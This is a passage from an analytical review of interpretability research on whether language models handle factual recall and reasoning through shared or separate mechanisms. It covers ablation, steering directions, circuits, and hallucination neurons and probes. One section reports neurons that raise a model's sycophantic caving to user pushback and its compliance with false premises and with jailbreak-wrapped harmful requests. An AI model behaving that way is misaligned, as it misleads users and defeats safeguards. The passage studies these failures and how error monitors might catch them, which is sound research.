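The design is Teuber's double dissociation with a control lesion added. At face value, the table shows an absolute crossover. The control lesion lowers both scores, so it provides the extra condition that state-trace analysis requires.

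But with 30 prompts per task, each prompt is worth 3.3 points, so drops of 14% and 15% both amount to four or five prompts. Suppose an ablation turned five right answers into wrong ones and changed no others. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. A change of 2% is less than one prompt, so the figures must be averages over several runs or measure something other than accuracy. Fartale and colleagues do not say which. They also do not give the intact model's scores, and some of the reasoning prompts are puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which a model of this size might well fail even before ablation.

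The report of the experiment also omits the size of the lesions. The analysis classed 15 of the model's 28 layers and 239 of its 784 attention heads as specialised for recall. Zeroing all of these would almost certainly leave the model unable to write a sentence, let alone reason as well as before, so the actual lesions must have been much smaller. The report doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for testing the ablations either. Without one, the selected components may matter only for the 60 prompts used to choose them.

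The prompts have problems too. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Supplying the facts is a reasonable way to keep recall out of a reasoning test, but here the model can skip the inference by remembering that Paris is in Europe or by copying the only continent in the prompt. The reasoning prompt also has 17 words and the recall prompt six, so a neuron could respond differently to them because of their length or because only the reasoning prompt contains "if".

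The paper's summary mentions three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, but the methods describe only one Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The paper's account of the layers is also inconsistent. It says that layers 0 to 6 mostly handle recall and layers 17 to 27 mostly handle reasoning, but the layers that passed cross-validation as specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those for recall included 17, 19 and 25.

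The conclusion could still be true, but the experiment adds very little to the case for separate mechanisms, and the reverse of the Merullo result is still missing.

### One direction with opposite effects

Recall and reasoning might not be separate even if thousands of prompts confirmed the table above. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a single variable that could produce the same pattern.

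They had GPT-4o score MMLU-Pro questions from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning each requires, and sorted the questions at 0.5. Some other tests went into one group or the other as a whole, such as GSM8K under reasoning and PopQA under memory. For each model, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction r, which points from memory questions towards reasoning questions. To intervene, they added a multiple of it to the residual stream h in one layer:

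h′ = h + αr

A positive α makes the model's state more like its usual state on reasoning questions, and a negative α does the opposite. The experiments used base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families.

As α rose from zero, its value in the intact model, all four models did better on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers in GSM8K problems. As α fell below zero, they did worse on GSM-Symbolic and better on the MMLU-Pro questions that rely on memory. With α tuned separately for each kind of question, Llama 3 8B improved from 41.1% to 48.3% on those memory questions and from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning questions. The intact model therefore seems to be a compromise between the two kinds of question.

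This variable could mislead someone looking for two modules, as λ could in the network that draws spirals and loops. Suppose one neuron always pushes the residual stream a short way along r, and another pushes it equally far in the opposite direction. Removing the first has the same effect as lowering α, so reasoning gets worse and recall holds up or improves. Removing the second raises α, so recall gets worse and reasoning holds up. An experimenter who ablated them one at a time would report a "reasoning neuron" and a "recall neuron" with a perfect crossover between them, even though neither neuron stores a fact or carries out an inference.

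Removing both neurons together would expose the mistake, because their effects on α would cancel out and the model would behave roughly as it did when intact. If the neurons belonged to separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning, removing both would impair both tasks.

However, Hong and colleagues have not shown that recall and reasoning use the same machinery, because a single setting could switch between two separate mechanisms. Of the three hypotheses, their result fits partial overlap rather well, since recall and reasoning would share one control but may differ in much else.

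The effect on factual recall is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Scores on PopQA, the purest recall test in the set, improved by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Scores on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro improved by 5.6 to 12.6 points, but these are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o judged to need less reasoning, so they may still require some. Hong and colleagues also use "memorization" to mean a failure to generalise to altered versions of a problem, which is broader than recalling a fact such as a birth date.

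That broader notion helps explain the sheep example. Lowering α slightly, to −0.05, improved GSM8K scores a little but reduced GSM-Symbolic scores. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models saw some GSM8K problems in training and partly remember the answers. If so, the GSM8K decline in the Merullo experiment may partly reflect lost memories of the test itself. Those lost memories can hardly explain the whole decline, because the edited model also did much worse at plain multistep arithmetic.

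In one example, moving the model towards recall removed an invalid inference. Asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency rises from f to 4f, Llama 3 8B reasoned that the wavelength falls to a quarter and concluded that the speed does too. With a negative α, it answered correctly that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency. The question comes from a set of 184 that the model had answered wrongly and whose position along r did not match GPT-4o's score. After the intervention, the model got 21% of them right. Because the set contained only wrong answers, the intervention could not have lowered the score. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random new answers would have been right at least 10% of the time.

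### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

The largest ablation study covers far more tasks and models but does not test factual recall. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a known network in the human brain.

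Every item has a twin with a different answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" is paired with "130 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to telling the twins apart, and selected the top 0.1% for each task, or roughly 1,300 to 2,500 neurons. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a second task, setting those neurons to the values they would have had on the second task's twin items.

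Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. Because the neurons came from one task and the test was always another, this gap can't be due to components that merely suit the items that selected them. The effect varied by domain:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
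|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Ablating language neurons hardly affected the other domains, and ablating the other domains' neurons lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. The contrast for social reasoning was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

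Han and colleagues also give an example of such a dissociation in a model's writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they instead zeroed its physical reasoning neurons, it drew false conclusions in good English. The example illustrates the average results but isn't further evidence for them, because it is a single question and used a much larger lesion (the top 5% of neurons).

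The overlap between neurons reproduced the four domains much better than measures of similarity between the prompts did. This is evidence that the domains don't just reflect shared vocabulary, such as the similar words in tasks about emotions. GPT-2, which fails nearly all of the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so the separation among kinds of reasoning seems to appear only in models that can do the reasoning.

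The size of the effect depends heavily on the ablation method. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from the twin item both deletes information and inserts evidence for the wrong answer, which Ahmad and colleagues would call a dose of −1. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method lowered formal reasoning by 32.9 points within the domain, compared with 8.0 for mean ablation and 6.2 for zero ablation. The gap between domains appeared with all three methods, but the 25.9-point figure is a poor guide to how much a model loses when the neurons only stop contributing.

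Larger lesions were less selective. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The components that matter most to a task are fairly specific to its domain, unlike the many that matter a little.

None of the four domains tests factual recall, which limits what this result can tell us about recall and reasoning. Physical reasoning comes closest, since the model needs to know that charcoal absorbs light or that a rubber duck floats, but those tasks mix knowledge of materials with prediction. Like Chen and colleagues, they also analysed only items that the model answered correctly in both versions, so these neurons may not be the ones that produce errors.

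The study also groups arithmetic, logic and computer code together as formal reasoning. This may be compatible with the Merullo result, although the two seem to conflict. Of the 20 formal tasks, nine are arithmetic and four are logic, so fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of formal tasks combine arithmetic with logic. The average of 32.0 could therefore be high even if ablating arithmetic neurons had little effect on logic.

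### Recall and reasoning in circuits

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) examines whether models separate formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to get things done. Its functional tasks include naming a country's capital, which requires factual recall, and supplying a plausible later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1842, which requires a simple comparison. The study therefore contains a small contrast between recall and reasoning, although it was not designed to test that contrast.

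They searched five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. A circuit is a small part of a model, made up of components and the connections between them, that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model when everything outside it receives misleading input. This method tests whether a set of components is sufficient for a task, so it complements ablation, which tests whether a component is necessary.

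The circuits had few connections in common. The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. These values are low, but even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country of a given capital had an overlap of only 0.43. What all the circuits shared was mostly a "backbone" of MLPs running through every layer.

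The picture changes if one asks how well the circuit for one task can do another. Hanna and colleagues score this as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is the performance of the circuit and m_∅ is the performance when the entire model receives misleading input. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two groups. On this measure the formal tasks formed one cluster. The two capital tasks formed another, apart from both the formal tasks and the remaining functional ones, which include the comparison of years.

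The clustering of the capital tasks is only weak evidence that recall has its own circuits, because it depends on one kind of fact and one very easy kind of reasoning. The tasks are also similar in wording and subject, which would make them cluster together anyway.

A module in the strict sense should be both necessary and sufficient for a task. Hanna and colleagues point out that if several circuits can each do the task, no single one is necessary, so none of them qualifies as a module. They cite self-repair as evidence that models have such redundant circuits.

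Han and colleagues found clear domains when they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which overlapped by 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. When they widened the selection to the top 5%, the figures became 14.1% and 10.2%, close to the low and rather uniform overlaps that Hanna and colleagues report. The first study counts neurons and the second counts connections, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that these seemingly contradictory findings could both be right, with a few quite specialised components among many that are not.

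### Early layers, late layers and written reasoning

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu separate knowledge from reasoning without damaging any part of the model. They asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions twice, first with a prompt to answer immediately ("fast thinking") and then with a prompt to reason in writing before answering ("slow thinking"). They treat accuracy on the fast answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy from fast to slow as the contribution of reasoning.

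Written reasoning raised the models' average score by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. The losses arise because reasoning can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Llama 8B, for example, got 60.3% of questions right when it answered immediately. Reasoning corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers, raising its score by 15.9 points, and changed 17.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, lowering it by 10.4, for a final score of 65.7%.

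Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in being less likely to abandon right answers. Llama 1B changed 52.6% of its right answers and Llama 70B changed 7.2%, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%. Llama 1B's correction rate may not reflect any reasoning, because choosing again at random from the four options would correct a quarter of the mistakes.

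Subtracting the fast score from the slow-thinking score does not separate recall from reasoning. The fast score includes some reasoning, because a model can reason without writing anything down, as the Qwen3 models did when they judged expressions in propositional logic for Chen and colleagues. The gain from slow thinking may include some recall, since each sentence a model writes may prompt the next fact. Both scores also come from an undamaged model, so there is no dissociation in the neuropsychological sense.

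Yang and colleagues also claim that knowledge resides mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. They base this on how similar each layer's activations are under the fast and slow prompts in one Qwen model and one Llama model. But one prompt elicits a bare answer and the other the start of an explanation. That difference alone should make activations in the later layers differ, wherever the model stores knowledge.

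The stronger experiments count against this claim, even though it resembles the early and late division that Fartale and colleagues describe. Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of 32, well into the upper part of the model, and damaged closed-book recall while preserving logic. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four of their domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with only language also prominent early on. If recall and reasoning do have separate components, those components are probably in the same layers.

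## Experiments on the errors themselves

When a model invents a birth date, it fails to recall the right one and then answers anyway. Removing the components that correct recall depends on can reveal where recall fails, but not why the model still answers. Several groups have therefore started from wrong answers and looked for what differs inside the model when it produces them. Their best evidence for a common cause links invented facts to several kinds of excessive compliance. The experiments did not measure invalid inferences, so this evidence does not extend to them.

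### How Gao and colleagues found H-neurons

Gao and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without once declining. This filter removes most lucky guesses and occasional mistakes. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the answer, since the surrounding words rarely make a response false.

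The next step was to measure each MLP neuron's contribution. If a neuron adds the vector h_j to the output of its MLP, and the whole MLP outputs h, the neuron's score at that token is

c_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 6 scores 0.05. The score ignores direction, so a high score doesn't mean that the neuron supports the answer the model gives.

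Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the answer words and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression, which estimates

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

where x lists the scores of all the neurons and θ gives each one a weight. Only the answer words of wrong responses counted as hallucination. The answer words of correct responses counted against it, as did all the other words, so that the regression would not simply pick out neurons that are active whenever a model states a fact. Training also penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the few that keep a positive weight, roughly 9 out of 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B.

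The table covers four of the six models. It gives the accuracy of classifiers built on H-neurons and, in brackets, the accuracy of classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. The BioASQ questions are biomedical, and the NonExist questions are about things that Gao and colleagues made up, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web searches) | BioASQ | NonExist |
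|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

On the three sets of real questions, H-neurons clearly carry some, but far from all, of the information about whether an answer is false. The results on questions about made-up things are less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B the H-neurons did worse than random neurons, and in Mistral 7B random neurons already reached 80.9%. The classifiers also worked on the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the signal probably arises in pretraining, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would suggest.

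### Turning H-neurons up and down

A neuron can predict errors without causing any. To test for an effect on behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran, and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, as in a question about a cat's feathers
- following a passage that contains fabricated information
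- abandoning a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- carrying out a harmful request wrapped in a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards

Raising α generally made the models more compliant on all four, and lowering it made them less so. The effect was steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. In some cases compliance dipped temporarily as α rose, perhaps because tripling an activation pushes a model into states that did not occur in training. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

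This is the best evidence so far that confabulation shares a cause with other failures. It would be stronger with a control, since the paper doesn't report scaling random neurons in the same way. More importantly, none of the four tests measures logical errors. The test of user pressure includes some mathematics problems, but only ones the model first solved correctly. It counts how often the model then gives in when a user objects, which is different from drawing an invalid conclusion from premises.

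The test with fabricated passages suggests that suppressing H-neurons might reduce invented facts but increase some logical errors. Suppose a user tells a model that all whales are fish and that all fish have gills, and asks what follows about whales. The valid conclusion is that whales have gills. If suppression makes the model less compliant, the model might reject the first premise and reply that whales have lungs, which is true but doesn't follow. Suppression would then have opposite effects on the two tasks, as λ had on spirals and loops.

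### Neurons with close substitutes

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In Gemma, classifiers using four to nine neurons reached 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Detection therefore replicates, at least in this family of models.

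The method's choice of neurons is unstable. Of the 22 it selected across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron it left out. This can happen because the method penalises absolute weights. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a weight of 2 on one of them incurs the same penalty as a weight of 1 on each, so small chance differences in the data determine which one is selected. A penalty on squared weights is smaller when the weight is split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones, and for NQ-Open none did. Even with the original penalty, refitting on resampled TriviaQA data gave sets that shared only about six neurons in ten.

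Suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy slightly, which looks like the wrong direction if they cause hallucinations. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on TriviaQA in Gemma (from 49.6% to 47.2%) and by 0.9 points on BioASQ in MedGemma. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both cases. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2% on TriviaQA, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop may not be specific to H-neurons. Cavus and colleagues nevertheless count these results as support for a causal role, because both drops were statistically significant. They concede that they did not check whether the intervention harmed the models' general abilities.

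Accuracy is also a poor measure of what H-neurons are supposed to do, because the scoring counted any refusal as incorrect. If suppressing them changed a model's output from 50 right and 50 wrong answers to 48 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 22 refusals, its accuracy would drop by two points even though it confabulated far less. In the published figures, that outcome would look the same as slight general damage.

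### Six kinds of question

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) applies the same kind of search to six domains in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, and the gap appeared in every model. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination is a family of processes that differ by domain rather than a single mechanism.

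The conclusion that hallucinations in different domains have different mechanisms would count against a common cause even within hallucination, but it goes beyond the evidence. Retraining a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed produced a set of neurons whose overlap with the original set averaged 0.467, so fewer than half of the neurons in either set appeared in both. If the method picks different neurons for the same domain, different neurons for two domains are weak evidence of two mechanisms. Two neurons may also be correlated on trivia questions but not on legal ones. A classifier trained on trivia that picked the neuron less predictive of legal errors would then fail to transfer, even if the same process produced the errors in both domains.

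The choice of neurons can make little difference. Cavus and colleagues' BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open classifier reached 0.809 on BioASQ.

The tasks are also a problem, because only one of the six domains, TriviaQA, is a straightforward test of recall. In the others, a model must identify a legal holding, label the sentiment of financial news, answer school science questions, judge whether an action is moral or spot a vulnerability in computer code. Every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, so the label covers errors on tasks of recall, inference and judgement, which also differ in the form of answer they require.

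The answer format could explain the strangest result, which is that the classifier trained on code scored only 0.210 on moral questions in Nemotron 4B. Reversing all its predictions would have scored 0.790. Vaddi and Vaddi think that neurons which signal error in one domain signal correctness in the other. But if the model says "yes" too often about vulnerabilities and "no" too often about morality, any neuron that responds to "yes" would predict errors on the first task and correct answers on the second, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination. The best transfer was between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other), which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared circuits for logical inference. Both of those tests are multiple choice, so their shared format could also explain the transfer.

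They also tried scaling the neurons in three models. Setting them to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and no level of scaling had a significant effect. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance rather than errors on ordinary factual questions. The three studies suggest that H-neurons affect how a model responds to pressure from a prompt more than whether it gets its facts right. Self-repair in later layers may also have hidden part of the effect of scaling.

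### A detector trained on reasoning benchmarks

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for a signal common to both kinds of error. Its detector examines a model's residual stream while the model reads a question and a proposed answer. One part follows how the stream changes from each layer to the next. Another records which of 128 learned regions the stream ends up in at the last word of the answer, and a third records the stream's direction at six middle layers. A small network combines the three parts' outputs into a score, and the detector chooses the candidate answer with the highest score.

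The researchers trained the detector on one reasoning benchmark at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B and training on ARC-Challenge, it chose the right answer 75.2% of the time on seven other reasoning benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for a probe on a single layer. They then applied it, with no further training, to factual tests. In the three FACTOR sets, the wrong options differ from the true completion of a text by a single fact. VitaminC asks whether a claim agrees with a piece of evidence. The figures are averages over the three training benchmarks that transferred best:

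| Factual test | Single-layer probe | Detector | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0% | 51.9% | 57.9% |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 55.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| VitaminC | 62.3% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

The detector beats the 25% chance level on FACTOR's four-option questions, so it clearly picks up something about factual errors. The researchers infer that it detects correctness in general rather than the soundness of reasoning. If they are right, a single monitor could catch both hallucination and faulty reasoning, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts.

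That inference depends heavily on what counts as "reasoning". Of the three training benchmarks in the table, two contain school science questions and one contains questions about common knowledge. Many of the wrong options in such tests are false statements, so the detector's training probably included factual errors that were counted as reasoning errors. VitaminC has the opposite problem, because it supplies the evidence and asks for a comparison, so it partly tests inference. A cleaner experiment would train the detector on syllogisms with invented terms and test it on birth dates.

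A detector that had learned only to notice implausible text could do fairly well on the three FACTOR sets, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the transfer. The last column shows that choosing the completion the model rated most probable worked better than the detector on all three. But implausibility can't be the whole signal, because choosing by likelihood scored 18 points lower than the detector on the reasoning benchmarks.

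The researchers also point out that factual answers fell only into regions that reasoning answers used too. But on the expert FACTOR questions, someone who knew an answer's region could correctly judge whether it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for calling every answer wrong. Regions that reveal so little about correctness hardly count as a shared mechanism.

Even if the signal is real, it shows what happens when a model encounters an error, not when it makes one, because the detector reads answers that someone else supplied. Nobody altered the signal to see whether either kind of error became more or less common. The two kinds could therefore produce the same signal through different mechanisms, just as influenza and malaria both cause fever.

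### When a correctness signal fails to transfer

Other probing studies have found a sharper boundary between factual questions and mathematics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded six models' activations at the end of a question, before the models began answering. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, and used this difference as a direction. The direction found with TriviaQA also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", a question's position along the direction also predicted that reply.

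One suggestion is that models may represent factual and arithmetical correctness separately, but the same direction also worked very well on single sums such as 5 plus 2, where it beat the best rival method by 28 to 39 AUROC points. The boundary therefore doesn't run between facts and arithmetic, and may instead run between answers that a model has more or less settled by the end of the question and answers that it still has to work out. A probe applied before the first line of a calculation may find no sign of a slip that the model will make in the fourth.

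That explanation doesn't cover every case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that directions that separate true from false statements on factual retrieval tasks largely fail on tasks that require counting facts. Training on a harder task did not help much. A probe trained on one counting task reached only 0.57 on the next, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the next task itself. Transfer also dropped quickly for arithmetic beyond a single operation. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on three sets of factual questions work on one another's questions, but the directions for most pairs of tasks are nearly at right angles.

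*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives a good reason not to read these results as a dissociation between mechanisms. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. Refitting the probe on HaluEval gave a score of 0.99, with a direction almost perpendicular to the first. Both benchmarks concern false statements, so if failed transfer proved separate mechanisms, hallucination would have at least two, and probably one for every benchmark. HaluEval items come with a passage and TruthfulQA items don't, and such differences in format can be enough to change the direction a probe finds. Training a single probe on several datasets raised its scores on two others by 23 to 42 points in three of the models, although mixing tasks did not help in the work on orthogonal geometries.

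Reasoning tasks share some signal with one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes for success and failure on every pairing of 25 reasoning tasks in two models. In each model, 587 of the 600 pairings did better than chance. Transfer among logical, temporal, spatial and linguistic tasks was fairly good, but transfer to or from arithmetic was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.63. This resembles the Merullo result, in which arithmetic declined and logic did not. Arithmetic errors may be a poor stand-in for logical errors in general. This matters because so many experiments use mathematics problems to measure reasoning.

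### Recognising a name

Probes detect states that accompany errors, but work on how a model decides whether to answer comes closer to identifying a cause. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this decision in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that favour declining to answer and are active by default, but are suppressed by other features when the model recognises a name. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model invented an answer about Batkin.

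A confabulation can occur naturally when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. For example, recognising a well-known researcher turns off the refusal, and the model then names a paper that someone else wrote. Ferrando and colleagues found directions for known and unknown entities in small Gemma models, which fits this account. They located the directions in a base model and showed that these affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

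This circuit would also let logical errors through, but only because nothing in it responds to the quality of an inference. The name Mary Shelley is familiar enough to suppress a refusal whether the model then fabricates her birth date, fails to account for her 1818 birthday not having come yet, or subtracts incorrectly.

Nguyen and colleagues searched more systematically for the components behind the decision to answer or abstain. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer, and trained the gates to raise the margin Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted this pressure, and a median of 5.2% of components did. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour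 abstaining act later and often do not outweigh them.

Making the components that favour answering ten times stronger nearly eliminated mistaken refusals, but making those that favour abstaining a thousand times stronger barely changed the rate of unsupported answers. A small classifier that read the circuit's activity did better, improving decisions about whether to answer by an average of 12.2 percentage points over the model's own margin. The circuit therefore contains useful information about unanswerable questions that is partly lost when the model adds up the components' contributions. It remains to be tested whether the circuit contains similar information about a faulty step in an argument.

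### Right information, wrong answer

A language model can get a fact wrong even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) distinguished two causes of factual errors in three models that are now old. They gave each model prompts such as "The capital city of France is" and translated the output of every layer into a ranking of possible next words. If the true answer never reached the top 1% in any MLP layer while the model processed the subject, they attributed the error to the early layers retrieving too little. If it did but the model still chose another word, they attributed the error to the later attention heads selecting badly.

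| Route to the wrong answer | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little retrieved in early layers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Retrieved, but not selected in late layers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

To test this causally, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the true answer. They then transferred the outputs of single components between the noisy run and the original one. Early MLPs mattered most for retrieval errors, and late attention heads for selection errors. Selection errors were also easier to correct, with 45% of the noise samples failing to correct them, compared with 86% for retrieval errors.

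The experiment covers only factual errors, and its prompts gave the model no natural way to abstain. Even so, it complicates the question of whether hallucination and faulty reasoning share a mechanism, because hallucination may have more than one mechanism. Selecting the wrong item from what the model has already retrieved, for example, looks rather like a failure of reasoning.

Newer models make similar mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek on 2,925 questions, some of which ask for the scientist who matches a full description. When the options were only names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.23%. Many errors remained even when the model could answer separate questions about each relevant fact. By this report's definitions, such an error is closer to a failure of inference than to a confabulation, although the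 benchmark counts it as a hallucination.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan ran a closely parallel experiment on arithmetic in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). They had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's upcoming answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, even on a test set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. When the two predictions disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake.

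Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the two numbers in the question almost perfectly from layer 5, but could read the correct sum well only from much later layers. This suggests that the probes weren't simply calculating the sum from those two numbers. The researchers conclude that the model computes at least a rough version of the right answer and then fails to use it.

Error detectors trained on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on the written steps of GSM8K problems that need only addition. This is good evidence for a consistent signal of arithmetic error, but Sun and colleagues did not test the detectors on factual errors. The signal was also hard to use for correction, as the model fixed at most 11.8% of the correctly flagged steps (about 21 of 178) when asked to redo them.

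Counting can fail in the same way. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" keeps an accurate running count but reports 6 or 8 after a long list of steps. A probe could recover the correct count from the model's activations on these trials.

These studies describe one type of failure in recall, addition and counting, in which the right information is present but the model outputs something else. That makes a shared late stage plausible, though the overlap would be partial because errors that begin with missing knowledge would bypass that stage. So far the similarity is only descriptive, since no experiment here has tested whether the late attention heads that select the wrong capital also select the wrong digit.

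*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares errors of recall and deduction within the same texts. The researchers trained probes to identify from a model's activations which operation a step of written reasoning performs, such as recalling a formula, deducing something or calculating. They then applied the probes to solutions in which Qwen3-8B had reached a wrong final answer. In steps that contained an error, the signals for deduction and arithmetic were weaker than in sound steps of the same type, while the signal for recall barely changed.

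Wrong deductions are thus slightly harder to identify as deductions from the model's internal activity than correct ones, while false recall is as easy to identify as correct recall. If so, a monitor could use this weak signal to catch some faulty inferences, but not false recall. The effect is small, however. Averaged over all operations, the AUROC was 0.971 in sound steps and 0.955 in faulty ones. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on about three quarters of a sample. "Recall" in these solutions also means retrieving mathematical formulas and theorems, which, unlike birth dates, are regular and widely repeated.

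### Comparing how often models guess

A simpler approach is to compare how readily different models guess. One measure is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it does not answer correctly. This is roughly the second factor in the formula for confabulation, the probability that a model answers when recall fails.

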